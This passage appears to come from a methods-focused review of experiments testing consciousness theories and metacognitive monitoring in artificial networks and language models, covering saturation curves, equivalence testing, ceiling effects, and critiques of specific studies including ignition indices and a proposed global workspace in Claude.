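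The experimenter has to intervene to distinguish these possibilities, for example by changing the activity in layer 10 so that the network switches from a correct answer to a wrong one while the question stays the same. Confidence should then change if it depends on the state that produced the answer, but not if it depends only on the question's difficulty. An equally large change in a random direction, which leaves the answer the same, controls for general disruption.

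A change in confidence would show that confidence depends on the first-order process, but not that it tracks that process accurately. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a neural network in which noise in the first layer lowered d′ but raised confidence, whereas a system that tracked its own errors would have become less confident. Noise in the second-to-last layer impaired meta-d′ more than d′, so a disturbance late in the network can impair monitoring more than first-order performance.

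Researchers have intervened in human monitoring too. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues asked 17 people to judge which of two noisy patches contained a grating. Each person answered with the left or right hand, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, either 100 ms after the stimulus or immediately after the answer.

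The premotor pulses did not detectably change accuracy, but they made confidence less informative when they hit the side of the brain that controls the unused hand. In Fleming and colleagues' regression model, confidence was then 0.52 points higher for correct answers than for errors if the pulse came before the answer, and 0.56 points higher if it came after. The differences were 0.74 and 0.71 when the pulse hit the side that controls the hand used to answer. Pulses to the primary motor cortex had no such effect. In a second experiment with a different visual task, premotor pulses again affected confidence.

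A pulse delivered after the answer cannot have changed the answer, so if it changes confidence, confidence must depend partly on processing that was still under way. This is better evidence of a later stage than a difference in onsets. It does not show whether the pulse disturbed the information about the decision or the process that turns this information into confidence. To show that the later stage monitors the decision, an experimenter would also have to alter the decision-related activity and find that confidence changes with it.

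## What counts as saturation?

The last part of the invented prediction is that monitoring will level off. *Saturation* here means that the process itself levels off. But people also call a curve saturated when it is still rising slowly, when it peaks and then falls, or when scores have reached the test's maximum.

| Pattern | What happens as the workspace grows | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
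| Approach to an asymptote | monitoring rises toward a limit, and further growth becomes negligible | beyond a size named in advance, growth still exceeds the smallest amount that counts |
| Slower but continuing growth | each added unit brings less improvement, but there is no limit | later units bring as much improvement as earlier ones, or improvement stops |
| Measure at its ceiling | monitoring keeps improving, but the score can't go any higher | scores stay level on a measure with room above them |
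| Rise followed by decline | monitoring peaks, then gets worse | scores after the peak fall by less than the smallest amount that counts |

A prediction of saturation has to say that the curve rises before it levels off, because a network that never learns to monitor itself also has a flat curve. It also has to name the measure, since two measures of the same artificial agent can level off at different capacities.

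### Two curves that separate late

Suppose the measure is meta-d′, which has no upper limit. Let x be the number of workspace units divided by 4, so the original networks, with 4 to 64 units, run from x = 1 to x = 16. One hypothesis is that meta-d′ equals x/(x + 4), which approaches 1 as x grows. Another is that it equals 0.20 + 0.15 log₂(x), which rises by 0.15 each time x doubles and never levels off.

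| Workspace units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| x/(x + 4) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 + 0.15 log₂(x) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Up to 64 units, the curves differ by at most 0.02. If the standard deviation across networks is 0.1, the average of 20 networks has a standard error of 0.022, so a difference this small was not detectable in the original experiment. At 256 units the gap is 0.16, which is easy to detect.

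Showing that growth has become negligible takes an even wider range of network sizes. Suppose "negligible" means less than 0.02 per doubling. The saturating curve still gains 0.13 between 32 and 64 units and 0.029 between 256 and 512, and first gains less than 0.02 between 512 and 1,024. Even if that curve is exactly right, the experimenter would have to test networks 16 times as large as the largest in the original experiment. If that is impractical, the verdict on levelling off is "undecided".

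As with a steep rise, the prediction has to specify the axis, because the second curve becomes less steep when plotted against units but is a straight line when plotted against doublings.

### Why a non-significant slope is not a flat one

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real slope, yet researchers often conclude that a curve is flat because its slope is not significantly different from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting a margin on either side of zero, based on the smallest effect of interest, and testing whether the slope lies between the two margins. This takes two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a slope at or above the upper margin and one to check whether they rule out a slope at or below the lower margin. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies entirely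 between the margins.

With a margin of 0.02 per doubling, the results could look like this:

| 90% interval for growth per doubling | Slope significantly different from zero? | Verdict on flatness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.008 to 0.018 | no | supported |
| −0.010 to 0.050 | no | undecided |
| 0.004 to 0.014 | yes | supported |
| 0.025 to 0.060 | yes | refuted |

Neither of the first two slopes is significant, but only the first has a confidence interval that excludes growth large enough to matter. The third slope is significant but too small to matter.

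In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated these predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar accurately say in their abstract that scale "does not detectably change" the pattern, but their later statement that scale does not change it is too strong. The interval includes an improvement of 0.17, which would be substantial given that the average correlation was only 0.24 even when models saw the exact test questions.

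A claim that monitoring doesn't improve is weaker than a claim that it stays flat, because it allows a decline. To support it, only the upper end of the interval has to fall below the margin. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' numerical ratings of their own states with measurements of the models' internal activity, and concluded that the match did not improve between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They estimated slopes per doubling within each model family, which is a suitable unit for an equivalence test. But one of their eight models was the only member of its family, so the slopes rest on seven models, and a non-significant slope from so few would be weak evidence against improvement.

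### Ceilings and censored values

A type-2 AUROC cannot exceed 1, so steady improvement must look slower as the score approaches 1. Suppose confidence is normally distributed on both correct trials and errors, with equal standard deviations, and the distance between the two means grows from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations. The type-2 AUROC is then 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. A graph of these scores seems to show saturation, even though the distance grows in equal steps.

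In *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, Wang and Li (2025) distinguish a ceiling from a performance asymptote. Someone at an asymptote has reached their true best score, whereas someone at a ceiling could have scored higher if the scale had gone further. Statisticians call a score at a ceiling *censored* because it shows only that the true value is at least that high. Treating censored scores as true ones makes averages too low and hides some of the variation.

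The *Tobit model* corrects for this by assuming that true scores follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a score below the maximum b, it uses the height of the curve at that score. For a score at the maximum, it uses the probability that the true score is b or higher, 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ). The estimated mean can therefore lie above the highest score on the scale.

Correcting for a ceiling can change an estimate substantially. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of the mood ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale. Each extra point of mood before class was associated with an estimated 0.28 extra points after class in an ordinary model and 0.63 in a Tobit model. The two models also handled repeated ratings from the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference.

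A Tobit model can't establish that a cluster of top scores is a ceiling, because that is one of the model's assumptions. The experimenter has to find out by using a harder test or a longer scale.

Sometimes the first-order task reaches its ceiling, rather than the monitoring. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave five GPT models 108 trials, each a choice between two diagnoses. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its type-2 AUROC could not be calculated. GPT-5 had the highest score of the others, 0.919, but its accuracy was 94.4%, so this score depends on only six errors. Researchers would need harder cases to tell whether monitoring had levelled off among the best models.

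Estimates, like scores, can be censored. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models to state their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions, then tried to correct their overconfidence. One method divides the log-odds of each stated confidence by a number T, so a larger T pulls confidence closer to 50%. Shen searched for the best T between 0.1 and 100, and the search stopped at the upper limit for 8 of the 22 combinations of model and task.

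Plotting these values as 100 would create a false plateau among the smallest models. A wider search would not have found the true values, because these models were right less than half the time. No T can move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so a larger T always brings a slight improvement. Shen marks the affected points with crosses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) similarly uses hollow markers at the edge of a graph for estimates beyond it.

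### Saturation and decline in the visual cortex

Neurons in the visual cortex respond more strongly as the contrast of a pattern increases, but usually by less and less. Researchers describe this with the Naka–Rushton equation:

R = R_max × Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ) + R₀,

where C is the contrast, R₀ the baseline response, R_max the most that contrast can add to it, C₅₀ the contrast that adds half of R_max, and n sets the steepness. The saturating curve in the earlier example is the same equation with R_max = 1, C₅₀ = 4, n = 1 and R₀ = 0. *Modulation of Visual Contrast Perception Associated With Dorsal Attention Network Connectivity* fits the equation to magnetic recordings from the human primary visual cortex.

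The fitted limit may lie outside the testable range. Contrast, for example, cannot exceed 100%. If n is 1 and C₅₀ is 30%, the response at full contrast has completed only 77% of its rise to the fitted limit, and the remaining 23% is extrapolated from the equation.

Because this curve can never fall, fitting it also can't reveal a decline. *Visual response properties of neurons in the superficial layers*, a study of mice, uses a version in which the exponent in the denominator is s times the exponent in the numerator. If s is 1, the response levels off, and if s is greater than 1, it eventually declines. But a fitted s above 1 doesn't prove that the response declined. With s = 1.1 and a numerator exponent of 2, the peak comes at 2.8 times C₅₀. If C₅₀ is 40%, the peak is at 114% contrast, which is above the maximum possible contrast of 100%.

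*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that no responses in V1, the first visual area, declined at high contrast. Responses declined at 4 of 120 recording sites in V2, the next area, and at 51 of 108 in V4. An average over V4 sites could therefore look flat because some responses were rising while others fell. The classification relied on fitted curves, and responses at only 11 of the 51 V4 sites declined for both kinds of texture the monkeys saw.

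Noise alone can produce a peak. If five network sizes have the same true score and equally noisy measurements, one of the four smallest will have the highest score 80% of the time, and monitoring will seem to decline at larger sizes. As with jumps, locating the peak with half of the data and measuring the drop with the rest is safer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, the ability of Qwen3 models to tell when using a tool is warranted rises from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3.5 family it peaks at 9 billion. Since this peak appears in a single family, it could be due to noise.

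Declines are more convincing when they recur. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varied the scale on which language models rated their confidence. On average, meta-d′/d′ was highest with a scale of 0 to 20 and lower with both coarser and finer scales. For every model, it was significantly higher with 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100, although accuracy hardly changed. Something other than worse monitoring can also cause a decline. For example, when researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices, a very strong vector can make the model's answers incoherent.

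### Does monitoring level off in larger language models?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing studies generally find better monitoring in larger models, but that the evidence comes from few models, which are either below 9 billion parameters or commercial and of undisclosed size. In some families of reasoning models, the smallest model had the most informative confidence, though the study tested only digit manipulation.

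Shen's results for the Qwen2.5 family on school science questions show no sign of levelling off:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 91.8% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.655 |

The largest increase in type-2 AUROC comes in the last doubling of model size, but the largest model made about 104 errors on 1,271 questions, so its type-2 AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.05. Accuracy also rose with size, which by itself tends to raise type-2 AUROC. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, but its type-2 AUROC was only 0.509.

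Stated confidence, by contrast, hardly changed with size. Its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both of Shen's tasks. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen toward this already high confidence. Someone who looked only at calibration might think larger models were better at recognising their errors.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) let models withdraw their answers and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than correct ones. On 90 questions about general knowledge and confidence, this difference fell with size in three Qwen models, from 30.1 to 11.2 percentage points, and rose with size in three GPT-5.4 models, from 17.1 to 27.7. In three Gemma models it went from 18.3 to 16.7 points, which Cacioli calls flat.

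The Gemma models range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, or 4.75 doublings, so the change is −0.3 points per doubling. But each model answered each question only once. If the smallest and largest models each made 20 errors and withdrew 30% of them, chance alone would give the slope a 90% interval of about ±5 points per doubling. That would be too wide to tell whether the slope is flat to within 2 points. The same noise makes the other two trends uncertain. The largest Qwen model was also a specialised coding model, so it differed from the others in more than size.

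Two other studies seem to disagree about whether monitoring improves with size. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that how well confidence separates correct answers from errors is "stable" across five models. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that this separation generally improves with size, with one method's AUROC rising from 0.7745 in a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.8406 in one with 120 billion. That is a rise of 0.013 per doubling, which would count as flat under a margin of 0.02 if the interval were narrow enough. Over the whole range, the rise is 0.066, which could matter to someone choosing between the two models. A prediction of flatness should therefore also limit the total change across the range. Both studies compared models from different families, so differences in training could have created or hidden an effect of size.

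Training can also change how scores vary with size within a model family. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, the model with 3 billion parameters had a type-2 AUROC of 0.601 before fine-tuning, lower than the models with 1.5 and 7 billion. After fine-tuning to judge their own answers, models of all sizes scored about 0.75. This plateau might reflect a limit of the training method or of the questions. Testing whether larger models could do better would require a different method or harder questions.

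## What have tests of consciousness theories on artificial networks found?

Researchers can easily switch off part of an artificial network's workspace and test the same network again a moment later, which nobody can do with a person. But whoever builds the network also decides which part receives which information and may build in the result, so an experiment on a network supports a theory only if the network could have behaved differently.

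Phua trained small agents to move around a grid by copying a program that always chose the correct move. The simplest agent reacted only to its current input, and a second also had a recurrent memory. A third had a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers, from which it chose its actions. A fourth also had a *self-model*, a module that produced a compressed summary of the workspace's contents, the agent's memory, its intended action and two measures of uncertainty. Phua doesn't claim that any of these agents is conscious.

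### A collapse built into the wiring

In the first experiment, an agent saw one of two cues, blurred by noise, and moved to one of two zones to show which it had seen. On half of the trials it also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros and tested the same 20 agents again. Their average accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%, but their type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares this result to blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories.

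The wiring made this result almost certain. The agents' confidence came only from the self-model, so without it, confidence stayed at about 0.54 on every trial. When confidence never varies, every comparison of a correct trial with an error is a tie, so the type-2 AUROC has to be 0.50. Accuracy could not fall much, because actions came directly from the workspace and not through the self-model. Someone who rejected higher-order theories would have predicted the same numbers from the wiring diagram, so the result favors neither those theories nor their rivals.

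Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but that would also require damage that impairs the task and spares monitoring. Removing the workspace did not spare monitoring, since type-2 AUROC fell to 0.49. The score of 0.92 also depends on how one treats agents that made no errors, for which type-2 AUROC is undefined. In a separate analysis that scored them 0.50, the average with an intact workspace was 0.86.

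Comparing the self-model with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, is more informative. Principal component analysis ignores whether the agent's answers are correct, whereas Phua had trained the self-model's confidence on their correctness. The self-model still predicted correctness only slightly better, with an advantage of 5.1% in AUROC. Much of the information needed for monitoring was therefore available without a self-model.

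An experimenter could test whether accurate confidence requires a self-model by training new agents whose confidence comes directly from the workspace and giving them the same feedback about correctness. If these agents also reached about 0.92, then accurate confidence would not require a self-model in agents of this kind.

### Graded and abrupt at once

In the second experiment, the agents saw two cues, remembered them while moving around and then reported them one after the other. Information about the cues could affect the agents' actions only through the workspace. Phua switched off some or all of the workspace's slots and measured how often both reports were correct.

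Phua also measured *decodability*, how well a simple classifier could read a cue from an agent's internal state while the agent could not report it. Decodability is the classifier's AUROC minus its AUROC when the labels are shuffled. A third measure, the *broadcast index*, measures how evenly each slot's similarity is spread over the other slots.

| Active slots | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
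| Both reports correct (20 seeds) | 99.5% | – | 28.1% | – | 0% |
| Decodability (5 seeds) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| Broadcast index (20 seeds) | 0.66 | – | 0.03 | – | – |

Task success declines gradually, while decodability stays level and then collapses. Phua considers both patterns consistent with ignition. The only result that would clearly have contradicted the theory was good performance with no slots, which the network's wiring made impossible.

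The level part of the decodability row isn't evidence of ignition either. AUROC cannot exceed 1 and is about 0.5 with shuffled labels, so a decodability of 0.51 is at its ceiling and could stay there even if the signal weakened. The classifier also had to distinguish only two possible cues, for which a single slot of 16 numbers is more than enough. A notebook would produce the same pattern, since it needs just one page to record which of two cues appeared.

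The drop in the broadcast index follows from its formula. If every slot is equally similar to every other, K slots give an index of

1 − 1/(K − 1),

which is 0.67 for four slots and 0 for two. With two slots, each has only one neighbour, so its similarity can't be spread over several. The index had to fall to about zero whatever the slots contained.

The decline in task success was less predictable, but its cause is unclear. The agents had learned to use four slots before Phua removed two, so they may have failed partly because they weren't used to working with two. Training new agents with two slots would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer slots.

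Phua says in a footnote that "ignition-analogous" means only an abrupt change between the tested settings, and doesn't claim a phase transition or a precisely estimated critical point. Phua also says that the agents are a test of limited capacity, not of competition for access. Information enters the first empty slot, or overwrites a fixed one if all are full. The design therefore lacks the competition and self-amplifying activity that are supposed to make ignition abrupt.

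### Predictions that could fail

The third experiment included a riskier test. Researchers who study consciousness in patients sometimes apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response, which is typically higher in people who are awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua used a burst of noise as the pulse and measured complexity by how little a compression program could shorten the record of the agent's later internal states. If this measure tracks integration in agents, as it is thought to do in brains, agents with a shared workspace should score higher than agents without one.

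Agents with a workspace scored much lower, averaging 0.33, compared with 0.78 for those with only a recurrent memory and 0.84 for those with neither. The standard deviation among the workspace agents was 0.02, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Phua suggests that they scored low because many parts of the agent repeated the same broadcast signal, and repetition is easy to compress. But the procedure was designed to disturb and record a workspace, which the two simpler kinds of agent lacked, so the scores may reflect different kinds of internal state. Phua concludes that the measure doesn't transfer straightforwardly to such agents, not that integrated information theory is false.

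Another explanation failed in the same experiment. Phua added noise to the workspace and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 75%. Agents without a self-model fell to 75% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 1 for the workspace's own activity. Agents with a self-model stayed above 75% even at 0.50, the most noise Phua tried, although in a smaller pilot two of five fell to 75% at about 0.17.

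The agents remained robust even when their actions bypassed the self-model, which is evidence against the apparent explanation that the self-model was filtering out the noise. Phua therefore attributes the robustness to the agents' overall design and training, but still summarises the work as showing that higher-order mechanisms provide "quality control".

Phua's last hypothesis was that two of the measures together would predict robustness better than either alone. The broadcast index and a version of the complexity measure together accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much accuracy fell in unfamiliar conditions, but agents with higher scores lost more accuracy. This fits poorly with the idea that the mechanisms behind the scores make agents robust. However, the hypothesis didn't specify a direction, so the direction of the result could not count against it.

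### Does monitoring help an agent?

Theories of consciousness are often taken to imply that self-monitoring is useful. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested this with agents that looked for food and avoided predators in a simple simulated world. Xie gave them three extra modules: one produced confidence, surprise and an allocation of attention, another predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead, and a third estimated how much time had passed, which adjusted how heavily the agent weighed later rewards.

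At first, Xie supplied the modules' outputs to the agent as extra inputs, which it could ignore. The outputs barely varied. In one agent that Xie examined closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and no agent's standard deviation exceeded 0.006. Artificially changing confidence by 0.5 had almost no effect on the agents' choices.

An output that hardly changes isn't self-monitoring in the sense used here. Xie did not train confidence to match success, so nothing in the training required the output to become informative. The module's only direct training signal was its error in predicting the next internal state. The experiment therefore shows that adding a module labelled "confidence" doesn't guarantee monitoring, but it can't show whether accurate monitoring would have helped.

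Xie then made the agents' behaviour depend on the modules. Lower confidence increased exploration, surprise triggered the workspace, and the predicted internal state was an input to the choice of action. The table shows how much food the agents found per death after 50,000 steps in a world with changing predators, poisonous food and unreliable observations.

| Agent (20 seeds each) | Food per death, mean ± SD |
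|---|---|
| No monitoring modules | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Modules added as optional inputs | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules integrated into decisions | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Larger network without modules | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

Integrated modules outperformed optional ones by 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.06), but they did not clearly improve on having no modules (0.15 standard deviations, p = 0.67). After 10,000 steps in the same world, they had no advantage over optional modules (scores of 0.84 and 0.87).

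The larger network is an especially useful control because it had about as many adjustable parameters as the agents with integrated modules. Its higher average suggests that extra capacity alone could explain any benefit. Xie acknowledges this and concludes that integration may only have undone mild harm from the optional modules. That harm is uncertain, since the agents with optional modules were not significantly worse than those with none (p = 0.14).

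Exploration was multiplied by 1.5 minus confidence. If confidence had stayed at 0.47 in the integrated agents too, this would only have raised exploration by a constant 3%. Measuring type-2 AUROC, or how well confidence predicted survival over the next few steps, would show whether the integrated modules monitored anything.

### What 20 seeds can exclude

Both studies used 20 seeds for their main comparisons. Phua notes that an experiment with 20 agents per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is enough to detect a fall from 99.5% to 28.1%, but not enough for most of Xie's comparisons. If the true difference between integrated and optional modules were 0.62 standard deviations, an experiment with two independent groups of 20 would find a significant difference only about half the time. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations with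 80% probability would take roughly 700 agents per group.

The data don't show whether integrated modules are better than no modules. The averages differ by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.26 if the groups are treated as independent. Relative to the score of 1.03 without modules, integrated monitoring could make agents anywhere from 16% worse to 26% better. This is evidence against a 50% benefit, but a 15% benefit remains compatible with the data.

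A result that appears in all 20 agents may still have exceptions. If 14% of all such agents behaved differently, a sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. More seeds would make such a miss less likely, but they would not help when the wiring guarantees the result, as it did for Phua's agents, which would all have a type-2 AUROC of 0.50 without their self-model however many were tested.

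### Measuring ignition across layers

Most language models have no part that their designers labelled a workspace, so a researcher has to look for signs of one. *The Ignition Index*, by Saman Rahbar, looks for abrupt changes between layers. At each layer, Rahbar trains a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to predict some property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical. Rahbar then fits a logistic curve like the one described earlier to the probe's accuracy as a function of layer. The index is the curve's steepness, β.

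Rahbar tested 12 models on seven tasks. Nine were ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. Two were Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism and carry information forward in a running summary. The last was Huginn, which passes its activity through the same block many times. Rahbar masked different proportions of the words, from none to all, which gave 504 curves. Their average steepness was 130.0 for ordinary transformers, 111.0 for Huginn and 68.7 for Mamba. Rahbar interprets the gap between ordinary transformers and Mamba as support for workspace theory, arguing that attention broadcasts information.

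In experiments on human ignition, brain activity jumps as the *stimulus* gets stronger, whereas in Rahbar's curves, accuracy jumps from one layer to the next while the stimulus stays the same. A property could become readable at a single layer because that layer computes it, even if it became gradually easier to read as more words were unmasked. Rahbar varied the share of unmasked words, so plotting accuracy at one late layer against that share could provide a closer test with the same data.

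The steepness values are also too high to interpret. The earlier formula, 4.39/β, gives a 10–90% width of 0.03 of a layer for a steepness of 130 and 0.06 for 68.7. Once β is well above 4, almost the entire rise fits between two neighbouring layers, where nothing can be measured, so the data cannot distinguish 70 from 130. If the curves instead treat the model's whole depth as 1, as the published graphs do, a steepness of 130 still gives a width of only 0.8 of a layer in a 24-layer model.

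In 116 of the 504 fits, β reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300. Rahbar notes that this happened mostly when few or no words were visible and the probe was close to chance. So some of the "sharpest" transitions came from curves that contained little information. Leaving these fits out reduces the averages to 77.2 for ordinary transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, but values this high are still hard to tell apart.

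### How strong is the difference between designs?

Rahbar reports p < 10⁻¹³ for the difference between ordinary transformers and Mamba. That figure comes from hundreds of curves, but curves from the same model are not independent tests of its design. The comparison involves nine ordinary transformers and two Mamba models, which had the second- and fourth-lowest average steepness of the 11. Two models picked at random would have ranks adding up to six or less 11% of the time. Even this calculation treats models from the same family as independent.

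The two Mamba models have averages of 111.5 and 78.9, so the reported combined average of 68.7 can't come from the same curves. Mamba 1.4B also scored higher than the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, so the two designs' scores overlap.

As a control, Rahbar trained the probes on shuffled labels. In the 11 models that completed the control, average steepness was 11.8, compared with 113.1 for real labels. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so accuracy should stay flat. The control is evidence that the index responds to real information about language, but it doesn't show that the index can distinguish an abrupt rise from a gradual one. Rahbar could test that by simulating curves of known steepness, with the same number of layers and realistic noise, and checking whether the fits recover the right values.

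### Predictions stated in advance

*The Ignition Index* includes four hypotheses, each of which rules out some results. Rahbar says they were preregistered and finalised before data collection, but does not name a registry.

| Prediction for steepness | Result |
|---|---|
| Huginn scores highest and Mamba lowest | Huginn scored below the average for ordinary transformers |
| Larger models in a family score higher | In Pythia, scores were 60, 173, 176 and 158 from smallest to largest |
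| Clearer input gives higher scores | Several models scored highest with many or all words masked |
| During training, scores jump when *induction heads* form, then keep rising | One model changed much earlier, and the other showed no significant change |

Induction heads, the parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated patterns, form at around training step 2,000. The hypothesis was that average steepness would jump at that point and then keep rising. In Pythia-410M, a statistical method for finding breaks detected a jump at step 256 instead, from 39.6 to 66.0. Steepness later settled at about 10 to 30, below where it had started. Rahbar calls the hypothesis partially confirmed, although both the timing and the later course were wrong.

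The training results also raise doubts about the measure. In Pythia-1.4B, steepness was near zero from step 4,000 until the end of training, yet the finished model averaged 175.7 in the main comparison. Rahbar used fewer sentences for the training analysis than for the main comparison. If the number of sentences can change a score this much, small differences between models or checkpoints mean little.

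After Huginn scored lower than predicted, Rahbar measured it again across repetitions of its recurrent block instead of across layers. Steepness rose to 234.8, which Rahbar says validates the original hypothesis in a "refined form". Repetitions may well be the more sensible axis for a recurrent model, but Rahbar chose them after the original prediction had failed. The new result therefore can't confirm that prediction, though it suggests one for other recurrent models.

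Rahbar did not set a steepness above which a transition counts as ignition. The plan included comparing straight lines, logistic curves and steps, which could have shown that a gradual rise fits better, but the paper does not report the result. Rahbar reports that most of the directional predictions failed. They were still worth making, because the failures show that steepness across layers doesn't behave as ignition was expected to.

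### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. To find what a model is ready to put into words, they first calculated how a small change in activity at each layer would affect the model's current and later output, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave a direction in the model's activity for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They call activity that combines a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the *J-space*. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

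Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space by its relation to verbal report, not reasoning, so they could test whether the model also reasons with it. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" in its J-space without writing the word. When the researchers swapped this representation for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

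The exchange might have worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by making exchanges at different depths in the model. Exchanging the unspoken step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than exchanging the answer, which supports the view that the model uses "spider" to work out the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. The researchers used a different method to find representations of the unspoken step, then split them into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. Swapping the outside part while holding the J-space fixed worked on only 6%. The outside part could have had as much effect as the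 inside part or more, so this is good evidence that the J-space has a special role in this kind of reasoning.

Workspace theory also implies that many different processes can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, animals, months and numbers in prompts containing 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that their method may miss how the model represents them. Both suggestions are reasonable, but because either could explain a poor result in one category, and the researchers set no minimum success rate in advance, such a result could hardly count against the workspace.

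### Which tasks are automatic?

If the J-space is a workspace, flexible reasoning should depend on it and routine processing should not. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages.

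If the model had continued in French, the prediction would have failed, at least on the natural assumption that continuing a text is routine for a language model. Another task is harder to classify. The researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through. The model still answered yes after the exchange, and they count this as automatic. But answering requires an explicit judgement about language, so they could plausibly have called the task flexible if the answer had changed.

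Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition and could not be tested. To keep it testable, a researcher would have to sort tasks into automatic and non-automatic before running the experiment, preferably with help from people who don't know how the model responds to exchanges.

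### Does the J-space ignite?

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have shown ignition. They found some competition for access to the J-space but say it is unclear whether this resembles the sharp competition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, agree that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", though they regard the discovery of the J-space as a landmark. They helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while it was in progress, and some later analyses responded to their questions.

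According to their account, in one of these analyses the model received ambiguous evidence. Early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. In another, the model performed moderately worse when it held a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. The J-space can hold about 25 active words at once, but these seem to belong to only about six coherent ideas across the layers. These results suggest selection and limited capacity. However, the change from ambiguity to a single interpretation happens across layers, as in Rahbar's curves, so it doesn't show how the J-space responds as a stimulus gets stronger.

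Dehaene and Naccache propose an experiment to test whether the J-space ignites. A researcher would show the same picture at many levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. If the J-space ignites, its activity should stay low and then switch on over a narrow range of contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At the threshold, repeated runs should produce two clusters of responses.

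Three changes would make this test harder to pass by accident. A transformer's internal activity is essentially the same each time it receives the same image, so each run would need different random noise in the picture. The researcher should measure the strength of J-space activity rather than which word ranks first, because the top word changes abruptly even when one word's score smoothly overtakes another's. The researcher should also compare the J-space with other activity in the same layers, because later layers might respond more steeply to contrast in general, even without a workspace. The prediction would fail if J-space activity rose as gradually as the other activity.

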